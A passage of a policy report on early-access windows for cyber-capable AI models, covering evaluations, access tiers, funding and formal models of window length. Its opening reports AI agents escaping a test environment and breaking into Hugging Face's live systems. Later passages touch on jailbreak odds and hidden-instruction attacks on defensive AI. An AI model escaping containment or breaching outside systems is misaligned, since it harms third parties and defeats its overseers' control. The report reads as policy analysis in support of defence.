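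OpenAI's own agents, not an outsider, caused the worst incident. In July, they escaped the test environment during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. They exploited an unknown flaw, used leaked passwords and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to 7AI's *OpenAI Put a Timer on the Defender's Window*. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to secure it. It later recreated the situation in a simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none.

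During a defender-first window, the public can't use the model, but the developer uses it throughout, often with fewer safeguards than customers will have. A longer window prolongs this internal use, which is a reason for the developer to secure its own test systems before the first partner gets access.

### The frontier in December

When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated networks it used contained deliberate weaknesses and had nobody watching for intruders. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its builders followed good security practice and, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), did not deliberately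 include a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. The fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

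The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, there was still no security team, and a setup mistake gave them a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The mistake probably doesn't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer models did have limits on other targets. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on hard challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

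GPT-6 Astra came out 149 days after the Glasswing announcement. In that time, the best models went from sometimes beating a weak network to reliably beating a hardened one. AISI also has a broader measure of progress, the length of security task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at the February rate, the length would grow about 2.4-fold in the six months between April and the opening of Anthropic's October programme.

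Open models are also trying to catch up with models that keep improving. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's tests, seven weeks after the release of the open model Kimi K3, which scored 32%. Some of the software flaws in ExploitBench may have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found two previously unreported flaws in V8 and used them in an exploit.

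### A fresh window for each model

Those two flaws are the best argument for restarting early access with every stronger model. Patches from the spring cover what Mythos Preview could find. A later model will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and defenders who had months with the old model have no head start on those. In June, Anthropic predicted that it would face the same choice again. In August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman urged defenders to use the time before open models caught up. He expected a capable open model as early as the end of that month.

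The problem is that new models arrive quickly. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview after 63 days, and Mythos 5.1 came 84 days after that. Suppose a partner finds a serious flaw on its first day of access, the maker fixes it within Anthropic's coming 30-day limit, and a customer installs the patch 43 days later, Verizon's median for the KEV flaws that organisations finished fixing. That takes up to 73 days, so even this fairly quick customer would patch the first flaw at about the time the next model was due. If every model had a six-month window, defenders would always be in two or three windows at once.

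Later windows could be shorter than the first, because the partners already have accounts, tools and people who know how to use the findings. Lior Div, whose security company 7AI sells such tools, says analysts at first repeat an AI system's investigations by hand, and hand over more work only after weeks without finding a mistake. Partners spent some of the first window on this checking. But experience with the tools does not help volunteers write fixes faster, or help a hospital with one maintenance slot a month install them sooner.

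### Safeguards instead of windows

OpenAI argued in April that its existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of its current models, and that versions of those safeguards should be enough for stronger models. Only models with deliberately relaxed refusals would need tighter control. On this view, the developer doesn't have to guess how long defenders need, because the safeguards keep the public version from ever being very useful for attacks. Everyone else can also use the model for ordinary work in the meantime, a large benefit that a period of exclusive access gives up.

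Safeguards have improved. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. The true figure should be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also has separate classifiers and can restrict suspicious accounts. However, Anthropic considers it likely that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models, and AISI made progress towards one for Fable 5 in a short test before release.

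Safeguards also get in defenders' way. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had complained of refusals from several companies' models by the time OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber. Fable 5 would not look for flaws at all for 84 days after its release, so a small software company outside Glasswing had to use an older model. Verification fixes this only for defenders who apply and are approved. Safeguards on Fable and Astra also have no effect on what an attacker does with a downloaded copy of another developer's model.

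As long as safeguards hold, a developer can therefore release a model to the public with its dangerous cyber capabilities blocked, instead of withholding it. Safeguards can't delay the arrival of a comparable open model, and defenders need early access to the unblocked model to use the time before then, even if the public has a blocked version. A new period of exclusive access is therefore worthwhile when a model can do something that its predecessors and open models can't. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, which is a weak case for a new period. The case is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra, which broke into a network every time after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

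## Who should receive early access

Early access to a model like GPT-6 Astra protects people only if the recipients use it to produce patches and other defences before attackers catch up. *Beyond Glasswing*, by the policy researchers Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), calls its approach "differential access", which means shaping who can use a cyber-capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term in a May 2025 report.

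The 2025 report described three approaches. With a low-risk model, the developer promotes access by releasing the model widely and encouraging defenders to use it. With a riskier model, it manages access by giving vetted users more than the public. If a model could give minor criminals the abilities of state hackers, the developer denies access by default and admits only a few organisations. It still admits some because defenders without access would be unprepared if a hostile state stole the model or built its own. Glasswing began close to denial by default, and Anthropic's October tiers are a form of managed access.

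The report chooses among defenders by how much depends on an organisation and how well it can use and protect the model. Organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, are "keystone defenders". Many power and water companies are just as critical but have few people who could run such a model. Independent researchers have the skill but are less critical and hard to oversee in large numbers, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model became more dangerous.

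The report also suggested that developers could agree to give major software makers 90 days to search their own products. That is long enough to find many flaws, but too short to protect everyone who uses the products. In Qualys's latest data, a fifth of the machine-level records were still open 91 days after CISA listed the flaw. Those 91 days exclude the time needed to find the flaw and develop a fix.

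Glasswing put much of this plan into practice. Ee and Kraprayoon now argue that managing access is not enough. They compare it with a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to make and distribute a vaccine but doesn't cure anyone. A hospital or port authority can't do much with just an account on a powerful model, so somebody has to decide which organisations need help first, build tools that fit their systems, and help them use those tools.

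### Comparing the candidates

The value of giving an organisation early access depends on how many machines its fixes protect, how fast it can act, how likely it is to leak or misuse its access, and what it could do without the model. Organisations whose fixes protect the most machines often need the model least, because they already have skilled staff, money and other models.

| Group | Machines its fixes protect | Speed | Risk of leak or misuse | Ability without the model |
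|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software vendors | Up to billions | Quick to fix, but users must install | Low, though spies target them | High |
| Open-source maintainers | Up to billions | Often slow, for lack of time | Hard to vet in large numbers | Moderate |
| Security firms | Their customers' | Can block an attack before a patch exists | Moderate | High |
| Cloud and network operators | Their own and many customers' | Fast where they control the machines | Low | High |
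| Banks | Mostly their own | Slowed by testing and approval | Low at large banks | High at large banks, low at small ones |
| Hospitals and utilities | Their own | Slow | High where security is weak | Low |
| Government defenders | Public networks, plus some help to others | Varies | Low at specialist agencies | Varies |

A large vendor can protect so many machines because it writes one fix for everyone who uses the product, but each machine stays vulnerable until the fix is installed. If a product ran on ten million machines and their owners patched at the pace in Qualys's latest data, 3.5 million machines would still be vulnerable after four weeks and 900,000 after a year. Customers still couldn't do better alone. A hospital that found the flaw could report it or block the attack, but it usually couldn't repair the vendor's program.

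Vendors that update their users' software automatically benefit more from early access. They also need to test carefully, because a bad update spreads just as fast. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

Makers of routers and other network equipment have a strong claim to receive access first, because their customers take a long time to install patches. Attackers also favour these products. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network. A browser maker that can update most of its users within days could receive access later and still get its users patched sooner.

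Cloud operators avoid some of the delay because they install patches on their own machines. They can't patch the systems that customers manage themselves, but like other network operators, they can filter out some attacks in transit. Security firms can also act before there is a patch, by sending customers a rule that recognises and blocks the attack. In Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity*, the cloud security firm Wiz reports using Opus to test more than 150,000 live systems a week. Opus is publicly available, so the figure is better evidence of security firms' reach than of their need for a restricted model.

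Security firms also make mistakes with secrets, as Calif did when it published its PHP attack video. For its tier that allows exploit development, Anthropic requires background checks, phishing-resistant logins, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. These rules make account theft less likely, but they would not stop an employee from publishing a secret by mistake.

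Open-source maintainers look after code that many large vendors build into their products. Most lack time to write fixes, and others can search the code for them. Direct access still helps maintainers reproduce a reported flaw and test a fix without waiting for the person who reported it. Public models can do some of this. The think tank Aspen Digital reports that the engineer Niels Provos reproduced Mythos findings using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so this result does not show that the older models match Mythos.

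Hospitals and utilities have the most to lose from an attack, but they may need other help more than a model that finds software flaws. The 2025 report examined five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including the one that shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. In three of them, the attackers exploited no major software flaw, and in the other two, badly configured systems were the larger problem. Five chosen examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a utility would often gain more from help finding an exposed remote login than from a list of zero-days.

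Specialist government defenders such as CISA should be among the first to get access, but a small town's IT office, like a hospital, needs a service that somebody else runs.

### Europe's banks

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why banks might find flaws faster than they can remove them. Regulators require them to test and approve changes, their services have to stay up, and they depend on suppliers and open-source projects for much of their software. They also run old systems that nobody designed with security in mind.

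The ESRB complains that access went mainly to American institutions at first and only later to EU institutions, and not in every member state. The June export order then cut EU institutions off from Anthropic's newest models. The ESRB concludes that European institutions can't count on early access to future models, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China.

Access is also unequal within the financial sector. Defensive tools, specialist staff and dealings with regulators cost a small bank almost as much as a large one. The ESRB suggests that banks extend their existing joint security projects to these models, which would spread the cost. Its report illustrates the danger with hypothetical scenarios and gives no probabilities, so it does not measure how much harm unequal access has done. The concern is still reasonable, because banks depend on one another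 for payments and a successful attack on a weak one can spread.

Nationality is a poor criterion for granting early access. If American power stations use a controller made by a European company, only that company can properly fix its flaws, so excluding the company leaves the power stations exposed. Manufacturers in China are a harder case because they must report flaws in their products to the state within 48 hours.

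### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face, the AI-hosting company that OpenAI's escaped agents broke into in July, was excluded in a different way, by the safeguards on AI models. Its staff wanted a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

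The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, and they say it would normally take days. No passwords from the log left the company.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the episode as proof that safeguards hurt American defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said they were the fastest way to equip every defender. The company's own disclosure was more cautious. It said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised others to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

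The case supports giving investigators permission to work with attack material. It is much weaker evidence for giving everybody early access to the strongest models, since GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being months behind them. Commey adds that nobody has compared how different models handle the same log or measured how often safeguards block legitimate investigations.

Defenders need permission before an attack starts. Anthropic's lowest tier now covers incident response, and the company aims to answer applications within two days. Aspen Digital reports that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, so a victim that applied in the first hour might not get an answer until the attack was nearly over. Commey proposes an emergency mode that a provider could switch on for identified responders. It would be limited to one case and keep logs that nobody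 could secretly alter.

Smaller organisations may not have Hugging Face's alternative of running a strong open model. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so a company may be able to download such a model but not run it.

### Receiving the findings without the model

Many defenders need only a patch or an alert. Claude Security gives Enterprise customers output-only access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic is working with security companies to build the model into their products.

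The rules for security companies depend on what their customers can do with the model. In a managed service, the company's staff run the model and check the results before customers see them. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a tool built for one defensive task and never see the model's raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

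If customers receive only the model's findings, neither they nor anyone who steals their accounts can steer the model into an attack, and a hospital can benefit without employing anyone who understands the model. But the findings can still be dangerous. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, yet an attacker can copy an open-source library and try to pass it off as their own. If the scan goes ahead, the attacker gets a list of flaws in software that thousands of others use.

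The security company's staff also have much more direct access than its customers, so a breach of the company could expose the model itself. Attackers can target the tool through the material it reads, too. CSIS describes attacks in which hidden instructions cause a defensive AI system to reveal private information or act against its owner.

Defenders who use output-only tools still have to test and install patches. These tools also suit routine tasks better than an investigation like Hugging Face's, where staff don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

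The 2025 report proposed a similar arrangement for the most dangerous models. A government or developer would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organisations' defences, imitating an attack by a state. The organisations would learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model.

### Paying for fixes

Most of Anthropic's support has come as credits for using its models. In April it promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits, and in August it launched the Defender Advantage Fund, with another $35 million for organisations that help open-source projects. The fund supports patching known flaws in widely used software, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making programs resistant to whole classes of attack. It began with a few large pilot grants.

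Credits pay for computing but not for a volunteer's time. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, so at that price $35 million in credits would pay for at least 1,750 searches of that size. Maintainers already have more findings than they can handle, so the credits will help them more if recipients spend them on writing and testing patches than on more searches.

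Donors have given much less cash. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, or about $900 for each of the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known patch in November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had provided $12.5 million in grants in March, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Some of Anthropic's money may be counted in both totals. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* announced another $5.5 million in cloud credits and funding, partly for training.

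CSIS wants Congress to pay for repairs in open-source software, smaller businesses and local utilities, and wants large technology companies to contribute tools and experts. Aspen Digital wants CISA to publish a catalogue of suitable models and harnesses, with worked examples and training. Many defenders have never done vulnerability research and can't tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Aspen Digital warns that giving them models without help checking the results "delivers noise without signal".

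Ee and Kraprayoon go further and would send engineers to work inside organisations that can't hire their own. They also want governments to promise to buy defensive tools that meet a set standard, because security companies have little reason to build products for small, poor customers. They point to the US health research agency ARPA-H, which is spending more than $40 million on hospital security alone, a larger sum than Anthropic's whole fund. The money is for tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, with digital copies of those systems for testing.

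### A few recipients, many or everyone

The case for giving early access to only a small group is that a few dozen companies make or run the software most other organisations depend on. The model's developer can check each of them thoroughly and monitor how they use the model. Each further recipient adds another account that attackers could steal, and usually protects fewer machines than those before it.

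But limiting access to a small group leaves out many people who maintain the components inside the large companies' products. It also didn't keep intruders out of Mythos Preview. The number of recipients a developer can safely admit depends largely on how many it can monitor.

A wide group of recipients can search code that nobody else sees, such as the programs a bank or hospital has written for itself. Commey also argues that extra maintainers bring knowledge of different languages, programs and settings, which a large company can't match by running more copies of the same search. But hundreds of recipients may scan the same popular libraries and flood the libraries' maintainers with duplicate reports. An AI developer could prevent many of these duplicates by having recipients search only their own code and putting one coordinator in charge of shared code.

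Supporters of immediate general release doubt that restricting access mainly delays attackers. Commey argues that withholding a model slows only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A state or rich criminal group can steal the model, copy it or use a rival developer's, while a small water company probably can't. The restriction may therefore delay the water company longer than the attackers. Aspen Digital likewise expects restrictions to achieve less as open models improve. General release would also end the lobbying for access and let everyone use the model for ordinary work.

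Commey acknowledges that less skilled attackers have the fewest alternatives, so a release could help them the most. Attackers can also use a new model immediately, while defenders must wait for patches. Substitutes are also better at some tasks than others. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at writing browser exploits, so the restrictions and safeguards on those models still withheld a level of capability that open models could not supply.

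The case for general release is strongest once the attackers who could do the most harm already have an equivalent model. Until then, a public version with working safeguards gives ordinary users most of the benefit.

### Who chooses, and who profits

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access can let a security company offer products that its rivals can't match. Anthropic now limits this advantage somewhat. By default, approved companies may use the model only on their own systems, and they need separate approval for each product or service they sell.

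Developers also profit from giving early access. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Commey points out that restricted access also gives a developer data about its users and makes them dependent on it, even if the restriction protects nobody. A developer may also release a model too widely, to win customers from a competitor while others suffer the attacks. A commercial motive is therefore a reason to check the security argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

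Anthropic decides who gets its lower tiers of access, but the US government helps review applicants for the top tier, so foreign defenders' access to it depends on American policy. The ESRB fears that a state could use access to put pressure on other countries.

In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. It could publish its criteria for access, hear appeals, and admit competing companies on the same day unless there was a security reason not to. It would have to work quickly, because every appeal would use up part of defenders' head start.

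## Formal models of the best window length

Regardless of who gets early access, the developer has to decide how long everyone else should wait. Each extra week lets defenders install more patches, but it also delays everyone else's use of the model. Several researchers have tried to calculate when a longer wait would do more harm than good.

The oldest of these calculations, in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), is about secret software flaws rather than AI models. A coordinator such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a reported flaw secret, and the software maker then decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes immediately, attackers learn about the flaw while users have no patch. If it promises never to publish, the maker has little reason to hurry, because it pays for the programmers while its customers suffer most of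 the damage from a break-in. The best deadline therefore gives the maker enough time to write a patch but not enough to put the work off.

A fixed end date for a defender-first window could put the same pressure on defenders. A browser maker that knows the public will get the model on 1 September has a reason to finish its repairs before then. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no such dates in 2026, so their partners didn't have this incentive. But a deadline wouldn't speed up overloaded volunteers, who can't work any faster.

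### A race with unequal steps

Landolt and colleagues apply the idea to the release of an AI model. The players in their model are a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and announces a window of W seven-day rounds. The defender gets the new AI model immediately, while the attacker has to use the previous one until the window ends. The developer can also release the new model to both at once or withhold it from both.

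The defender and attacker then race to deal with the same flaws. In each round, each can attempt one step on one flaw, and the defender has more steps to complete.

An attacker with an exploit can attack in every remaining round. Once the defender has published a patch, the attacker can also skip the search and try to build an exploit from the patch.

An attack on a completely unpatched population does one unit of damage per round. If half the machines have the patch, it does half a unit. Publishing a patch always works, but every other step on the way to a patch or an exploit may fail and need another attempt a week later. The chance of success depends on which AI model the player has:

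| Step | Chance per week with Opus 4.6 | Chance per week with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Write an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Build an exploit from a patch | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes 1/0.31, or about 3.2 weeks, on average. Adding up the steps shows why early access helps. With Mythos Preview, the defender needs about ten weeks to publish a patch. An attacker with the same model has an exploit after about seven weeks, three weeks before the patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes almost 12 weeks, so the patch comes out first.

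Users then need time to install the patch. Landolt and colleagues allow nine weekly rounds for this, based on Edgescan's mean of 63 days for the software sector. In their model, about 11% of machines get the patch each week until all have it.

The researchers solve the game backwards. They first work out the best choices in the last of 48 rounds, when neither player has to think about the future. That tells them what each position is worth at the start of that round, so they can work out the best choices in the round before, and so on back to the first. They repeat this for every possible window and subtract the loss caused by delaying the public release.

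If the developer always releases to both sides at once, better AI barely helps the defender. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and only reduces the defender's losses from 13.79 units to 13.22. Both sides work faster, but users don't install patches any sooner, so the attacker gets more weeks to attack unpatched machines. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fall to 9.47.

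For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best window is 12 rounds (84 days) if there is one flaw and 24 rounds (168 days) if there are two. Compared with immediate public release, the 24-round window saves the defender 3.48 units and cuts the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

### How much the 84 and 168 days depend on the assumptions

Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on what a week's delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values. An intermediate window is best only within part of that range. If delay costs too little, there is no reason to end the window, and if it costs too much, there is no reason to begin one. For their main result, they chose 0.05 units per week, a value at which an intermediate window is best. The result is therefore not independent evidence that an intermediate window is best in reality.

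The chosen value, 0.05 units per week, means that delaying the public release by 20 weeks does as much harm as one week of attacks on a completely unpatched population. Nobody knows whether that is roughly right. At this value, a 24-week delay does 1.2 units of harm, much less than the 3.48 it prevents. At 0.145 units per week, the delay would do as much harm as it prevents, and the developer would do better with a shorter window or none.

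The number of flaws matters just as much. Going from one flaw to two doubled the best window, and the researchers did not go beyond three because the number of possible positions in the game grows exponentially. Anthropic reported more than 5,000 flaws to maintainers in 2026. In the model, a single defender works on one flaw a week, while real software has hundreds of teams working at once, so the pattern does not imply that thousands of flaws need a window of many years. But a model with two flaws also can't include a queue like the one that built up behind Anthropic's scans.

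Other models do include queues. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) represents an organisation as a network of connected systems. Each system has a limited capacity for repairs and hidden flaws, and new code keeps adding more flaws. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can deal with them, the growing backlog makes the reports harder to sort and gives attackers more ways to move between systems. No end date for early access can fix that backlog, as in the invented queue of ten reports a week.

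*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that the number of attackers working on a flaw can grow as long as it stays unpatched. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. In a hypothetical example, defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every 43 days, but the number of attackers working on each unpatched flaw doubles every 30 days. After 129 days, only an eighth of the flaws are left, but each has about 20 times as many attackers, so total attacks are about two and a half times the starting level.

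Landolt and colleagues underestimate how long patches take to install. Edgescan's 63-day figure is an average, but they use it as the day the last machine is patched. Because machines in their model are patched at a steady rate, the average machine waits only about 32 days, and there is no long tail of machines that stay vulnerable for a year. Slower installation would probably change the best window, but the model would need to be solved again to find out by how much.

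GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates in the table. The researchers had it play five roles, including a malware analyst, a defensive specialist and a compliance officer, and gave it benchmark results and documentation for the AI models it was judging. In each role, it estimated how often an AI model would complete a given step in a week. This is a reasonable way to turn test scores into the numbers this kind of formal model needs, but the five roles are likely to share GPT-5.1's mistakes.

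Some of the estimates also look slow. At the estimated rate of 29% a week, an attacker with Mythos Preview would need more than three weeks on average to build an exploit from a patch. In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model produced its first exploit in under an hour, although it failed on more than half of the patches. Any error here may not matter much, because Landolt and colleagues found that their results depended least on this rate and most on how quickly defenders write and test patches.

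The researchers checked their result on one flaw by drawing 150 sets of success rates from the range of the panel's estimates. A window was best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview, with a median of 12 weeks and most results between 9 and 15. For the older step from GPT-4o to o4-mini, the median was 25 weeks. The check covers only disagreement within the panel, because the delay cost and installation speed stayed the same in every draw. The researchers say their calibration supports early access as a strategy but does not give a precise duration.

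The formal model's most serious gap on window length is its assumption that the attacker can't get a comparable AI model elsewhere and must wait until the developer opens access to the new one. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests within weeks, and open models trail by four to seven months. A 168-day window could easily continue after the restriction has stopped holding attackers back.

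### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey includes substitute models. In this model, a window works only if a defender has protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. The chance of this depends on three quantities:

- τ (tau) is the length of the window.
- μ (mu) is the defender's speed. If the defender has not finished, the chance that it finishes in the next short period is μ times the length of that period. The average time to finish is 1/μ.
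- λ (lambda) is the same thing for attackers looking for a substitute, so they take 1/λ on average.

Both rates stay constant however long the two sides have been trying. The chance that the defender has not finished after t days is then e^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λt).

For the defender to succeed at time t, it must have been unfinished until then, it must finish at that moment, and attackers must still have nothing. If the two sides' progress is independent, these chances multiply to e^(−μt) × μ × e^(−λt), which is μe^(−(μ+λ)t). Adding this up over every moment from the start of the window to its end (in calculus, integrating from 0 to τ) gives the chance of success:

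**μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))**

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender would win if the developer never released the model. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the end of the window. A longer window only moves the bracketed part closer to 1, so no window length can raise the product above the fraction. Raising the fraction itself requires faster defenders or slower attackers.

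Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of success, and so does a window that never ends, because attackers almost always win the race long before the year is over. If attackers found substitutes faster still, and the head start were the only benefit of waiting, the best window would shrink towards zero.

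The formula describes one representative defender. Commey leaves out patches that don't work, leaks by the selected defenders, and differences in how quickly organisations install patches.

### Why 1.72 years is not a recommendation

Commey also uses a broader model to find the best window, assigning values to the benefits of wide access, the harm from misuse, and the permanence of releasing an AI model's weights. With the standard inputs, the best window is 1.72 years, much longer than any in the 2026 programmes. This figure is not a suitable basis for planning an access window.

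The search allowed windows of up to two years, and the best window it found was close to that limit, so Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation. The inputs are also illustrative. One is that attackers take just over a year on average to find a substitute, about two and a half times the 150 days in the worked example below.

Extending the window from one year to 1.72 years also adds little to the head start. With the same inputs, the formula's chance of success rises only from 70% to 72%. The extra months help because the window in this model ends when the weights are published, so waiting delays a release that can't be reversed and the misuse that follows. A developer that keeps control of its model has less reason to wait. Anthropic, for example, ended its first window by offering Fable 5 as a hosted service, which it was able to switch off three days later.

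The 1.72-year window was also only slightly better than publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, scoring −1.067 against −1.112 on an arbitrary welfare scale. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the range of inputs Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction was best in 8% of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32% when they were wide. In one group of cases with fast substitution, the best window was either a few days or almost two years, and the two scored about the same.

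### A worked example

The success formula is more useful than the 1.72-year figure because a developer can put in its own estimates. The following example, which is original to this report, estimates how likely an organisation is to install a patch before a window closes and before attackers have a substitute.

We can estimate the defender's speed from Verizon's 43-day median for the KEV flaws that organisations finished patching. If half of the defenders finish within 43 days, then e^(−43μ) = 1/2, so μ = ln 2/43, or about 0.0161 per day. If attackers take an average of 150 days to get a substitute, which is within AISI's range for open models, then λ = 1/150, or about 0.0067 per day. The ceiling is then 0.0161/(0.0161 + 0.0067), or 71%.

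If every patch were ready on the first day of the window, the chance of success would be 35% for a 30-day window, 62% for 90 days and 69% for 168 days. Extending the window from 90 to 168 days adds only seven percentage points because most organisations that will patch in time have already done so by day 90.

But patches aren't ready on the first day. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find a flaw and publish a fix. Defenders succeed only if attackers don't get a substitute during those 60 days, which has a probability of e^(−60λ), or 67%. They then have τ − 60 days to install the fix, so their chance of success is 67% of what the formula gives for a window of that length.

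| Window | Patches ready on day 0 | Patches ready on day 60 | Ready on day 60, with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 84 days | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| 90 days | 62% | 23% | 18% |
| 168 days | 69% | 43% | 32% |
| No end | 71% | 47% | 34% |

The 60 days leave only a month of a 90-day window for installation, so extending the window to 168 days adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success instead of seven. Of the two windows that Landolt and colleagues calculated, the 84-day window has a 20% chance of success and the 168-day window has a 43% chance.

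Sixty days is a guess, and real fix times vary widely around it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on language models and software flaws, reports that Google's Chrome browser team took a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 to fix flaws reported by outsiders. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. The Zero Day Initiative gives software makers 120 days, but its median was 148 in the most recent quarter in the review, based on only 28 fixed cases over six weeks. None of these figures includes the time needed to find the flaw.

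If finding and fixing took 30 days instead of 60, a 90-day window would have a 43% chance of success, the same as a 168-day window with the slower fixes. Saving those 30 days would therefore let the public get access 78 days sooner without lowering the chance of success. If the whole process took 148 days, a 168-day window would have only a 10% chance, and a 90-day window would end before a fix was ready to install.

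The results also depend heavily on the assumption about when attackers get a substitute. At a constant rate, they have an 18% chance of getting one in the first month. If a substitute instead arrived on exactly day 150, the chance of success with the 60-day delay would rise to 38% for a 90-day window and 77% for a 168-day window, though the last 18 days of the longer window would add nothing. Reality is probably somewhere in between, because training a comparable model takes time, which makes a very early arrival less likely, but GPT-5.5 shows that it can happen.

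### Adding leaks and the number of recipients

Outsiders can also get into the restricted model itself, as the forum users did in April. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes to the same capability add up, so a leak rate of 1/300 per day would raise λ from 1/150 to 1/100. The chance of success at 168 days would then fall from 43% to 32%, and even an endless window would reach only 34% (last column of the table).

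This assumes a leak is permanent, which fits stolen weights better than a stolen account. The same column applies if nothing leaks but attackers take an average of 100 days, instead of 150, to find a substitute.

Because any recipient can leak the model, the effect of the window's length depends on the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient leaks the model once every 60,000 days on average, or about 164 years. With 200 recipients, there is a leak every 300 days on average, as in the table. With 50 recipients, there is one every 1,200 days, which raises the chance of success at 168 days from 32% to 40%.

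But the additional 150 recipients may find and fix some flaws sooner than the first 50 would. If they cut the time to a published fix from 60 days to less than about 40, the larger group has the better chance despite its leaks. With better monitoring, the larger group would be preferable even if it saved less time. The example treats all recipients as equally useful and careful, so it can't show whether a particular bank or maintainer should be among them.

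### When a short window is worse than none

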